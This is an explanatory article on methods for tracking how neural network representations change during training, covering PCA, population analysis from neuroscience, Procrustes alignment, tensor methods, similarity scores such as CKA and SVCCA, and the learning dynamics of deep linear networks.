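# Tracking how neural network representations change during training with PCA and population analysis

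## Neural populations, training checkpoints and principal components

Researchers who study how artificial neural networks learn often record a network's internal activity at many points in training and compare the recordings. Each recording can hold thousands of numbers per input, too many to read individually, so they summarise it. Many of their methods come from neuroscience, where recordings of many brain cells at once pose the same problem. The best known is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most.

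An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in a series of layers. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that the input produces across the layer's units. Training usually starts from random weights. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an optimisation rule adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Anyone with the checkpoint can run the network as it was at that point on any input and record every activation.

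### What a loss curve leaves out

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its loss usually falls along a smooth curve. That smoothness is weak evidence that the learning itself is gradual, because the curve is an average over an enormous number of predictions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, took the average apart. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and followed its loss on individual tokens, each in its own context. A typical token's loss stayed on a high plateau, fell over a short stretch of training and then stayed on a lower plateau. They fitted each record with an S-shaped curve:

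ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1; τ is the time of the drop, λ its steepness, Δ its size and ℓ_post the final plateau. Many tokens drop early and progressively fewer drop late, and the sum of these drops reproduces the smooth total. The same token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so noise probably doesn't explain the timing. The S-shape is weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues chose it as a simple way to pick out the main drop in a noisy record.

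*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives a smaller example from the language model BERT. One version was trained with a penalty that suppressed attention patterns matching a sentence's syntax. Its loss on held-out text fell gradually, but its ability to use contexts of different lengths improved in separate jumps, starting with the longest contexts. In ordinary BERT the jumps seemed simultaneous, but they came later in training, when the checkpoints were further apart, so separate jumps could have looked like one. The same problem can affect any claim that a change was sudden.

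Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, object that the loss collapses all variation into a single number. Their method splits each change in the loss into contributions from separate directions in weight space, then groups the examples whose losses change in similar ways. On synthetic arithmetic and English text, it recovered groups that correspond to recognisable skills, each with its own breakthrough.

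*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examined models' internal activations, whereas the evidence above concerns how well models predict. The paper used two families of language models with public checkpoints, EleutherAI's Pythia, whose models all saw the same text in the same order, and AI2's OLMo-2. During training, the activations in the last layer first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread over many more, then concentrated again. The loss fell almost without interruption, and its curve has no feature that corresponds to these reversals.

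Changes like these are often called phase changes, meaning abrupt, qualitative changes in a network during training. The term is descriptive and does not imply a phase transition in the physicist's sense. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, several measures shifted together around training steps 230 to 250. The variety of incorrect words in the model's text peaked and then collapsed, fragments fused into complete words, and the statistics of word counts moved sharply relative to what random scatter would give. The paper interprets these simultaneous shifts as an abrupt internal restructuring. That is plausible, but all of these measures come from the text the model produced, so they show when a change happened but not what changed inside the model.

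A related phenomenon is grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples.

### Why neuroscientists turned to populations

For much of the twentieth century, neurophysiologists recorded one cell at a time and asked what made it fire. This worked for cells that respond to something specific, such as a place cell in the hippocampus, which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. But an experimenter has to read many place cells together to determine the animal's position across a whole room.

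Work on decisions in the leech made a stronger case for studying cells jointly. Electrode experiments had identified individual "command" neurons that could set off swimming or crawling, which suggested that a few cells determine the choice. In 2005 Kevin Briggman, Henry Abarbanel and William Kristan recorded many neurons at once using dyes whose optical signal changes with a cell's voltage. They repeatedly gave the leech's nervous system the same stimulus, which was followed sometimes by swimming and sometimes by crawling, so differences in activity between the two kinds of trial could not come from the stimulus.

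The activity of some single neurons differed between swimming and crawling trials before either behaviour was evident, and combinations of neurons differed earlier still. The researchers found those combinations with PCA followed by linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. The analysis also identified one neuron, cell 208, as a candidate for influencing the behaviour, and the team tested its causal role by injecting current. Lowering its voltage biased the leech towards swimming, while raising it biased the leech towards crawling or delayed the swimming.

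Briggman and Kristan later counted the cells in one ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, that oscillated with each behaviour. They found 90 for swimming and 188 for crawling, with 84 cells in both groups. Because almost every swimming cell was also a crawling cell, labelling cells individually would not have shown how the two behaviours differ.

Cunningham and Yu (2014), in *Dimensionality reduction for large-scale neural recordings*, give three reasons to analyze neurons as a population rather than separately. The first is statistical. A single neuron is noisy, so experimenters usually average its activity over many repetitions, which erases whatever was particular to one occasion. If they record many neurons together, they can pool across cells instead. Population analysis also lets them test hypotheses about the structure of joint activity, and explore the data when they have no hypothesis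 yet. The statistical reason is weaker for artificial networks, because a researcher can read every unit without measurement noise and repeat an input exactly, but the other two still apply.

### What learning does to population activity in animals

*Signatures of task learning in neural representations* (Gurnani and Cayco Gajic, 2023) reviews how the activity of neural populations changes as animals learn. Some studies find that activity spreads over more dimensions and others find that it contracts into fewer, depending on the brain region. In motor cortex and associated areas, activity often contracts during skill learning. The review therefore gives little reason to expect that learning leaves the same mark on every population, which could then be looked for in artificial networks.

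One of the more informative cases comes from a brain–computer interface, in which a decoder turns recorded motor cortex activity into movement on a screen or of a device. Early in learning, variability private to individual neurons contributed heavily to performance. Over trials, the population came to rely on variability that the neurons shared, which occupies fewer dimensions. The experimenters then ran the shared and private parts of the signal through the decoder separately, and the shared part produced faster and more direct movements. This is better evidence than a drop in dimensionality alone, because it connects the drop to the movements the activity produced. Gurnani and Cayco Gajic also note that in motor learning generally, low-dimensional activity may simply reflect an easy task and an animal whose behavior has become more uniform.

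Learning can also rotate the directions that carry information without changing how many there are. Suppose a downstream neuron responds to the weighted sum w·x, where x is the activity of its input cells and w is the strengths of their connections. A change in x perpendicular to w does not affect the sum. Neuroscientists call such directions "null" and those that do affect the sum "potent". A circuit can store information in null directions. In mice that heard sequences of sounds, the auditory cortex moved its record of earlier sounds onto a direction perpendicular to the one it used for incoming sounds, so the two did not interfere. The mice were not performing a task, so the experiment cannot show that task demands shaped this arrangement.

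Monkeys that learned decoder A and then decoder B provide a cleaner example of a large change in population activity that leaves behaviour unchanged. When the experimenters switched back to A, the monkeys' activity had shifted along A's null directions, and performance did not suffer. The altered activity also gave better control through B, so it may have been a trace of what the monkeys had learned.

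Other changes concern how activity evolves from moment to moment. After mice learned a visual discrimination, their primary visual cortex carried more information about the stimulus, although the information coming from outside, as estimated with models fitted to the recordings, did not increase. The change was better explained by the circuit accumulating relevant input over a longer time. PCA is poorly suited to finding this sort of change because it ignores the order of data points in time, so shuffling the moments of a recording does not alter its principal components.

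The review also covers artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back onto one another. These networks tend to compress their representations during the part of a task that requires a decision, and one study traced this compression to randomness in the training updates. It is not yet known whether the learning rules of real synapses have the same effect.

The review concludes that experimenters should follow the same neurons throughout learning, since otherwise they cannot tell whether an existing pattern has been refined or a new one has appeared. This is hard in a living brain, but it takes no extra work within one training run of an artificial network, because unit 57 in one checkpoint is still unit 57 in the next.

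### How principal component analysis works

The derivation here follows Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*. The table X has one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p units, so each entry is one unit's activation on one input. Subtracting each column's mean from its entries gives the centred table X*, which shows how each unit's activation departs from its average. The cloud of points is then centred at zero.

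The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, S = X*ᵀX* / (n − 1), which has p rows and p columns. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual units. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two units tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

Now choose a direction in the space of units, a list a of p numbers with length 1. Projecting the centred data onto it gives every input a single coordinate, and the variance of those coordinates is aᵀSa. PCA looks for the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. Without the restriction to length 1 the problem would have no answer, since doubling a would quadruple the variance. The standard device for a maximum under a restriction is a Lagrange multiplier λ: one maximises aᵀSa − λ(aᵀa − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

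Sa = λa

A direction that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S: multiplying it by S stretches or shrinks it without turning it. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ shows that aᵀSa = λ, so each eigenvalue is the variance along its own direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the first principal component. The second has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. An input's coordinates along these directions are its scores. (Some statisticians reserve "principal component" for the scores and call the entries of the eigenvector "loadings".)

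The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the units, which is also the sum of the diagonal of S. The share of variance that component k explains is λ_k divided by that total.

An example with two units can be worked by hand. Let each unit have variance 3 and let their covariance be 2:

S = [[3, 2], [2, 3]]

The eigenvalues are 5 and 1, the solutions of (3 − λ)² − 2² = 0. For λ = 5 the eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which both units rise. For λ = 1 it is (1, −1)/√2, the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The total variance is 6, so the first component explains 5/6, or 83%, and the second 17%.

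If an input puts the first unit 2 above its mean and the second 1 above, its score is (2 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.12 on the first component and (2 − 1)/√2 ≈ 0.71 on the second. Reconstructing the activity from the first score alone gives (1.5, 1.5), which preserves the average of the two units but loses the difference between them. No other single direction gives a smaller total squared error over the data set. But if the network's answer depends on which unit is more active, the discarded 17% contains the information that determines the answer.

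The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because (−1, −1)/√2 solves the equation as well as (1, 1)/√2, so a plot can flip between checkpoints even if the network has not changed. The components also depend on the scale of each unit's activations. Multiplying the first unit's activations by 10 changes the covariance matrix to [[300, 20], [20, 3]]. The first component then lies almost entirely along the first unit and explains 99.5% of the variance, although the correlation between the two units is unchanged. If a few units' activations grow much larger during training, those units can therefore dominate the leading components. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before the analysis brings the share back to 83%, but it also gives a barely active unit the same influence as a very active one, which may be undesirable.

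The number of components to keep is a matter of judgement. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a cut-off at 70% of the variance as common but subjective, and a plot on paper can show only two or three components, however much variance they explain. In their example, they analysed nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explained 78.8% of the variance and represented overall size, since all nine measurements entered it with the same sign. The second explained 16.7% and represented an aspect of shape, since it contrasted length with height and width. Interpreting these components required looking at the loadings and knowing about teeth, and the units of a neural network rarely have meanings as obvious as those of tooth measurements.

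### Activations, outputs and weights

PCA works on any table of numbers, and researchers apply it to different tables from the same training run. In trajectory PCA, each row of the table is a whole checkpoint, written as one long list of numbers, and training appears as a curve. Bends and turning points in this curve may not reflect special events in training, because PCA can produce them even from a smooth path.

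| What the table holds | A typical row | A principal component is | A study that tracks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | one input's pattern across a layer | a direction in the space of units | Li and colleagues |
| Outputs | one checkpoint's losses or predictions on a fixed set of inputs | a set of answers that change together | Wang and colleagues (by fitting curves, without PCA) |
| Weights | all the weights of one checkpoint | a joint change in many weights | Kangaslahti and colleagues (who combine it with the loss) |

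A finding about one of these tables does not carry over to another. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights, perhaps greatly, but the network still gives the same output for every input.

A layer's activations can also change while the network's outputs stay the same. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) describes networks by how similar the activity is for each pair of inputs. Rotating the whole pattern of activity in a layer changes what every unit responds to, but it preserves all these similarities and performance need not change. Something similar may underlie representational drift in animals, where the tuning of individual neurons keeps shifting while behaviour stays stable.

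A network's outputs can also improve while its hidden representations hardly change. In very wide networks under a certain scaling, called the lazy limit, the similarities between hidden representations stay fixed throughout training. Each weight moves very little, but the small changes add up at the output. A researcher who tracked only the similarities would conclude that the network had learned nothing. For wide networks trained by gradient descent, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues give an equation that governs the outputs. It depends on the similarity of the activations, the similarity of the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each unit, and the current error on the training examples. Recordings of activity alone are therefore generally not enough to predict how performance will develop.

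The same caution applies to weights. In a standard exercise, a perceptron, which has a single layer of D weights, w, learns to imitate a "teacher" with fixed weights w*. With random inputs, its average error on new examples depends on only two numbers, the squared length of w and its overlap with w*, each divided by D. If w rotates around w*, its length and its overlap with w* stay constant, and so does the error. PCA on the weights would still detect the rotation, and a large enough rotation would appear as the first principal component.

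## Comparing the same population at different checkpoints

A training run yields one table of activations for every checkpoint. Running PCA separately on each table makes the plots hard to compare because the axes can change between checkpoints. The direction of greatest variance may differ between step 1,000 and step 2,000, the arbitrary signs can flip, and the components can change order. Suppose two directions have variances 5 and 4 at one checkpoint and 5 and 6 at the next. The second direction is now the first component, so a graph of "PC1" over training switches from one direction to the other and shows a jump, although the activity changed only slightly.

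Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare people or experimental conditions. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026) wrote *From Signals to Trajectories*, a guide to PCA for brain activity recorded from outside the head. They say that direct comparisons need a single set of axes for all the data.

Whether a change between checkpoints is visible can depend on the method, as an example with two units shows. At checkpoint A, four inputs give unit 1 the activations −3, −1, 1 and 3, while unit 2 stays at 0. At checkpoint B, unit 1 stays at 0 and unit 2 has the activations −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the same inputs. Both units respond differently at B, but the inputs keep the same positions relative to one another. If a researcher runs PCA on each checkpoint separately, the first component explains 100% of the variance both times, and each input has the same score at both checkpoints. The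 change appears only in the loadings, which are (1, 0) at A and (0, 1) at B.

### Pooling the checkpoints

One remedy is to stack the tables, with a row for every input at every checkpoint, and run PCA once. In the example, this gives eight rows. The squares in each column add up to 20, and the covariance between the columns is zero because one of the two units is silent in every row. The covariance matrix is therefore (20/7) times the identity matrix, and each component explains half the variance. Because the eigenvalues are tied, any two perpendicular axes can serve as the components. Whichever axes are chosen, pooled PCA shows the line of points rotating by 90 degrees between A and B.

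The pooled analysis needs two dimensions, although the activity at each checkpoint has only one. A count of pooled components therefore mixes the directions in use at any one moment with the movement between moments. If the layer's average activity drifts during training, the drift can take over the first component, unless the researcher subtracts each checkpoint's own mean before stacking. The choice of checkpoints matters as well, because a period with more checkpoints contributes more rows and pulls the axes towards itself. (Pooling can also combine many training runs, if the columns describe outputs, since the units of separately trained networks do not correspond.)

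These points bear on *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content* (2021), in which Shine, Li and colleagues studied a small digit classifier. They ran PCA both on pooled data and separately on each epoch, or pass through the training examples. The network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 100 units each, and 10 outputs. They analysed 64 of its 100,000 training epochs, the first 30 and then others at growing intervals.

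They first divided training into periods using modularity, a measure of how strongly a network's connections form tight clusters with few links between them. At first, accuracy rose while modularity stayed flat. Modularity then rose with accuracy (correlation 0.98) and fell late in training, after accuracy had levelled off. A second network trained on handwritten letters went through a similar sequence.

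In the pooled PCA, 120 of 994 components explained about 80% of the variance. Along the leading components, the points for different digits overlapped heavily at first. In the middle period, the points for each digit spread out. Later, the digits moved farther apart while the examples of each digit moved closer together, which the paper describes as untangling. The shared axes make these distances comparable across epochs. But 784 of the 994 columns held pixel values, which training cannot change, and after standardisation those columns supply most of the variance. Nearly half of the analysed epochs also came from the first 30, so the axes are weighted towards early training.

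The results for separate epochs are harder to interpret. The share of variance explained by the top ten components fell sharply in the middle period, which the paper calls a collapse in dimensionality. But a smaller share usually means that activity has spread over more directions, so it is unclear whether dimensionality rose or fell. The boundaries between periods also vary within the paper, with the middle period ending at epoch 8,000 in the main text, 700 in one figure caption and 300 in another. The evidence for the order of events is stronger than the evidence for their timing or for the claim that modularity and dimensionality changed together.

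### Fixing the axes from the final network

A researcher can instead compute components once, from the fully trained network, and project every earlier checkpoint onto them. This suits questions about when the final representation took shape. In the two-unit example, B's first component is (0, 1). All four inputs score 0 on it at A, and they score −3, −1, 1 and 3 at B. The signal seems to appear between A and B, although A already distinguished the inputs just as well. With axes fixed from A, the same signal would seem to vanish. Reporting how much of each checkpoint's total variance falls within the retained components helps guard against these misreadings. At A, none does, a sign that its activity lies along other directions.

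In the conference poster *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) asked whether single units or principal components better reveal the order in which features develop. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and projected the activations from every epoch onto the final network's principal components. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance converged progressively, some only in the last epochs. Single units showed no such division into early and late developers.

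The ordering stayed the same when Chen and Bonner added a spatial constraint that made units with similar functions cluster together. They conclude that components, not neurons, are the natural basis for understanding visual learning. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found similar evidence in a fully trained network, the older image classifier AlexNet. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, they report that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations of the network than single neurons did.

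Fixed axes can by themselves produce part of this ordering. Suppose the final activity has two components with variances 100 and 1, and the activity at an earlier checkpoint is identical except for a 10-degree rotation in their plane. The earlier scores on the first component correlate almost perfectly with the final ones (above 0.999). On the second component the correlation is only 0.49, because the rotation mixes some of the much larger first component into those scores. The second component therefore looks less developed, even though both directions are 10 degrees from their final positions. Single units usually mix large and small components, so they would show no clear ranking.

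Theory also predicts that high-variance features develop first, so Chen and Bonner's account may well be right. To separate the two explanations, one could rotate the final activations by a realistic amount and see how much of the ordering appears without any learning. An ordering alone doesn't support the stronger conclusion that components are the natural basis, because the researcher had already ranked the components by variance.

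### Rotating one checkpoint onto another

Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation that brings one checkpoint's activity as close as possible to another's. Let X and Y be the centred tables from two checkpoints, with the same inputs in the same order. The method chooses a matrix R to minimise

‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and I is the identity matrix. The restriction allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains non-negative strengths, the singular values. The best choice is R = UVᵀ, and the squared distance that remains is

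‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values)

In the two-unit example, ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 20 and the only non-zero singular value is 20, so the remaining distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. The distance was 40 before the rotation, so rotation explains the entire change.

Two networks trained from different random initializations need this kind of alignment because their units do not correspond. Checkpoints from a single run share the same units, so the rotation between them is itself a finding, which is lost if a study reports only the distance after alignment.

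A rotation of p units also has p(p − 1)/2 free parameters, or 130,816 for a layer of 512 units, so with few inputs it can make unrelated activity look similar. Fitting R on some inputs and measuring the distance on others guards against this.

### Factoring units, time and training together

When each input unfolds over time, as in an animal's trial or a recurrent network's run, the data have three dimensions: units, moments within a trial, and trials over the course of learning. PCA needs a flat table, so it has to merge two of these. Williams, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales*, kept all three with tensor component analysis (TCA). It approximates the activity of unit n at moment t of trial k as

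x(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ wᵣ(n) · bᵣ(t) · aᵣ(k)

Each component r has a weight for every unit, a time course bᵣ(t) within the trial, and a strength aᵣ(k) on each trial k. Slow learning appears as a trend in aᵣ(k) across trials, while bᵣ(t) describes the fast activity within a trial. For a network that processes each input in a single pass, inputs can replace time points and checkpoints can replace trials.

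TCA's components need not be perpendicular, and under fairly mild conditions only one set of them fits the data best. In PCA, by contrast, if the axes did not have to be perpendicular, many other sets of axes would describe the same subspace equally well. The two-unit example violates TCA's conditions because the two components it needs, such as one for unit 1 at A and another for unit 2 at B, have the same profile over inputs, so other pairs fit equally well.

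Within a TCA component, only the strength can change from trial to trial. If a signal gradually moves to new units, TCA has to represent the move as one component fading while others grow. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that such fixed patterns can miss slowly evolving representations and sequences in which neurons fire one after another. Their extension, sliceTCA, forms each component by multiplying one list by a table instead of multiplying three lists. A component can then have, for example, one strength per trial but a separate time course for every unit. This flexibility adds more numbers to fit and interpret.

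### Following individual units with M-PHATE

The methods so far mostly draw inputs as points. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) instead drew each hidden unit as a point, once per epoch, to show how units group together and move during training. Their method, M-PHATE, describes a unit by its activations on a fixed sample of inputs. It subtracts the unit's mean activation, which would otherwise dominate the comparison, and divides by the standard deviation, because the next layer can always cancel a change of scale.

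M-PHATE then builds a network of links. Within an epoch, two units have a strong link if they respond similarly to the inputs. Across epochs, each unit has links only to itself, again stronger where its responses are similar. The link strengths, rescaled to add up to 1 for each point, define a random walk over all units at all epochs. The method compares where walks of t steps from two points are likely to end, using the distance

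‖log Pᵗ(i) − log Pᵗ(j)‖

where Pᵗ(i) lists the probabilities of each destination from point i. Finally it arranges the points on a page so that their spacing reflects these distances as well as possible.

Gigante and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with three layers of 64 hidden units, trained for 300 epochs. Units made large jumps at first and smaller steps later, and units that responded most to the same digit grouped together, often across layers. The team also measured how well the plot preserved each unit's nearest neighbours. It kept 95% of the ten nearest at other epochs, about the same as t-SNE, a popular plotting method, but only 26% of the ten nearest among other units in the same epoch. That 26% was the best of the methods compared, and t-SNE in its ordinary form reached 6%, but it still means that most of the close neighbours shown within any one epoch are wrong.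 The orderly sequence of epochs is also partly a result of the method's design, which links each unit to itself over time.

In a second experiment, Gigante and colleagues studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They trained networks with two layers of 400 units on a succession of digit tasks. The networks that performed best tended to keep their arrangement of units when the task changed. Networks trained with Adam, a common optimisation rule, did worst, and their arrangement tended to collapse at each switch. The validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) also changed rapidly at those moments, so the event was visible in the loss curve, but the plot also showed which units changed their function. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the approach to recurrent networks, where hidden units also change from one time step to the next.

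### Comparing similarities instead of coordinates

Another family of methods avoids axes altogether by comparing relations between inputs. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare brain regions, people and species, the researcher first computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs at one checkpoint. A common choice is one minus the correlation between their activation patterns, although ordinary distance also works. The same calculation at another checkpoint gives a second list, and the score is the correlation between the lists:

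RSA(A, B) = corr(d_A, d_B)

In the two-unit example, the distances between inputs are 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2 at both checkpoints, so the score is 1. RSA cannot detect a rotation or an exchange of roles between units. It also cannot detect a uniform expansion, because the correlation would stay at 1 if training doubled every distance.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced, allows much more to change without affecting the score. It first runs PCA on each table and keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance. Next it searches for one weighted combination of components from each table such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average

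ρ̄ = (1/k) Σᵢ ρᵢ

where k is the smaller of the two numbers of components kept. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of two image classifiers, at many times in training, with the layers of the finished network. Layers near the input settled into their final form first and later layers followed, except at the very top. This suggested a cheaper way to train, in which they froze the lower layers one after another.

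Because each combination can use any weights, SVCCA ignores stretching as well as rotation. A component could grow from 2% to 40% of the variance without lowering the score, provided SVCCA retains it at both checkpoints. A more serious problem arises when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that any score unaffected by invertible linear maps is then the same for all representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. This is because a linear map can turn any of these representations into any other.

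The average also weights every direction equally, however little of the layer's activity it accounts for. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the correlations with the final network kept changing long after performance had levelled off. They compared the 100 directions that had settled most by mid-training with the 100 that had settled least. The first group stayed stable, while the second soon lost its similarity to other checkpoints, so they regarded it as noise. To correct for this, they weighted each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. Without the weights, a researcher could mistake continuing drift in unimportant directions for continuing learning.

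Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), now one of the most widely used measures, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). For centred tables X and Y,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. Equivalently, CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs, XXᵀ at one checkpoint and YYᵀ at the other. It is the cosine of the angle between them when each table is read as one long list. In the two-unit example, the numerator is 20² = 400 and the denominator is 20 × 20 = 400, so CKA is 1 and shows no change. CKA is closely related to RSA, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a "whitened" form of RSA under certain conditions.

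CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, but it does respond when some directions stretch more than others. It also weights components heavily by variance. Suppose two checkpoints share a component with 90% of the variance, while the remaining 10% lies in one direction at each checkpoint and the scores along those two directions are uncorrelated. CKA is then 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. A tenth of the variance has been replaced completely and the score has barely moved. (How hard a feature is to compute can also affect how much it counts in such scores.)

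### How far to trust a similarity score

Kornblith and colleagues checked CKA on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the better of two versions of SVCCA. On transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well, so the gap depends on the kind of network. They compared separate networks in this test, and didn't test whether a small drop in CKA between two checkpoints means anything for the network's behaviour.

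A high CKA can arise by chance. If two layers of p units have random, unrelated activity, their expected CKA over n inputs is roughly p/(p + n). With 1,000 units, this is 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000. When the units far outnumber the inputs, random activity places all inputs about equally far apart, so the two similarity tables match. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about this effect, which unbiased estimators correct. Shuffling the order of the inputs at one checkpoint also gives a baseline for chance similarity.

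Low CKA scores can also be misleading. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to at most the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the signal and P the number of data points. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 data points, that is about 0.1. A single outlier can also lower CKA sharply. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical copies of a representation and moved one input's activity in one copy. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate.

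Duplicated features can also lower the score, and duplication could plausibly occur during training. If many units come to copy the same feature, that feature gains weight in the similarity table even though the layer contains no new information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive linear CKA towards zero, and that RSA is also sensitive to it. It also shows that high linear CKA implies high Procrustes similarity once the scale has been matched, so agreement between those two measures is weaker confirmation than it appears.

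The evidence is mixed on whether the scores track what a network does. The 2023 survey covers one comparison, using BERT and an image classifier, in which Procrustes and CKA tracked differences in behaviour better than measures based on canonical correlation. Across a wider set of tests, no measure was consistently best.

The largest of these checks is less encouraging. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size and random seed. One task was to remember the latest value of each of three inputs, which could be +1 or −1. The networks solved it in much the same way, with eight stable states, one for each combination of values, and similar routes between them. SVCCA nevertheless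 grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings.

The team also found cases where a trained and an untrained network of the same type had higher SVCCA similarity than two trained networks of different types. Checkpoints from one run always share an architecture, so part of their similarity may come from that alone. A score of 0.9 between an early checkpoint and the final network is hard to interpret without the score between the untrained network and the final one.

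## Why representations can change in stages: a solvable network

A similarity score can show that a representation changed, but not why it would change suddenly rather than gradually. For deep linear networks, a simple type of network, mathematics can explain why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of such a network exactly and found long plateaus followed by rapid transitions. The solution also gives the hidden activity at every moment, so one can calculate what PCA would show.

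### The network and its modes

The network has an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer, and each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the hidden layer does not let the network compute anything new. But it does change how the network learns, because the effect of adjusting W₁ depends on the current W₂, and vice versa.

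The solution assumes that the units are linear, the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance in every direction), and the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous. It also assumes that the weights start small, equally strong in both layers, and arranged so that different parts of the task do not interfere.

With whitened inputs, the course of training depends on the data only through one table, Σ, which holds the correlation of every output with every input. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes:

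Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern across the inputs, v, to a pattern across the outputs, u. Its singular value, s, measures how strong the link is in the training data.

Each mode then grows independently of the others. Let p be the strength with which the first layer carries the mode's input pattern into the hidden layer, and q the strength with which the second layer carries it on to the output. The network's version of the mode has strength a = pq, and gradient descent moves it towards s:

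τ dp/dt = q(s − pq), τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The constant τ sets the unit of time. Each layer learns at a rate proportional to the other layer's weight, so while both are small, neither moves much. If p = q, the two equations combine into

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow near zero, where there is little to build on, and slow again near s, where little error remains. The solution is

a(t) = s·E / (E − 1 + s/a₀), with E = exp(2st/τ)

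where a₀ is the starting strength. This matches the formula in the 2013 paper, which writes u for a. At t = 0, E is 1 and the formula gives a₀, and as E grows, a approaches s. Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which a mode is half learned:

t½ = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at t = ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33, and a mode of strength 1 is half learned at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45.

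The rise from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 0.73 time units for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one, whatever the value of a₀. Making a₀ a thousand times smaller only delays the midpoints, to 2.49 and 6.91. A smaller a₀ therefore makes each rise look more abrupt on a plot of the whole run.

A network without the hidden layer learns the same modes without these stages. Each mode's strength follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) from a start near zero, so every mode is half learned at about t = 0.69τ, whatever its final strength s.

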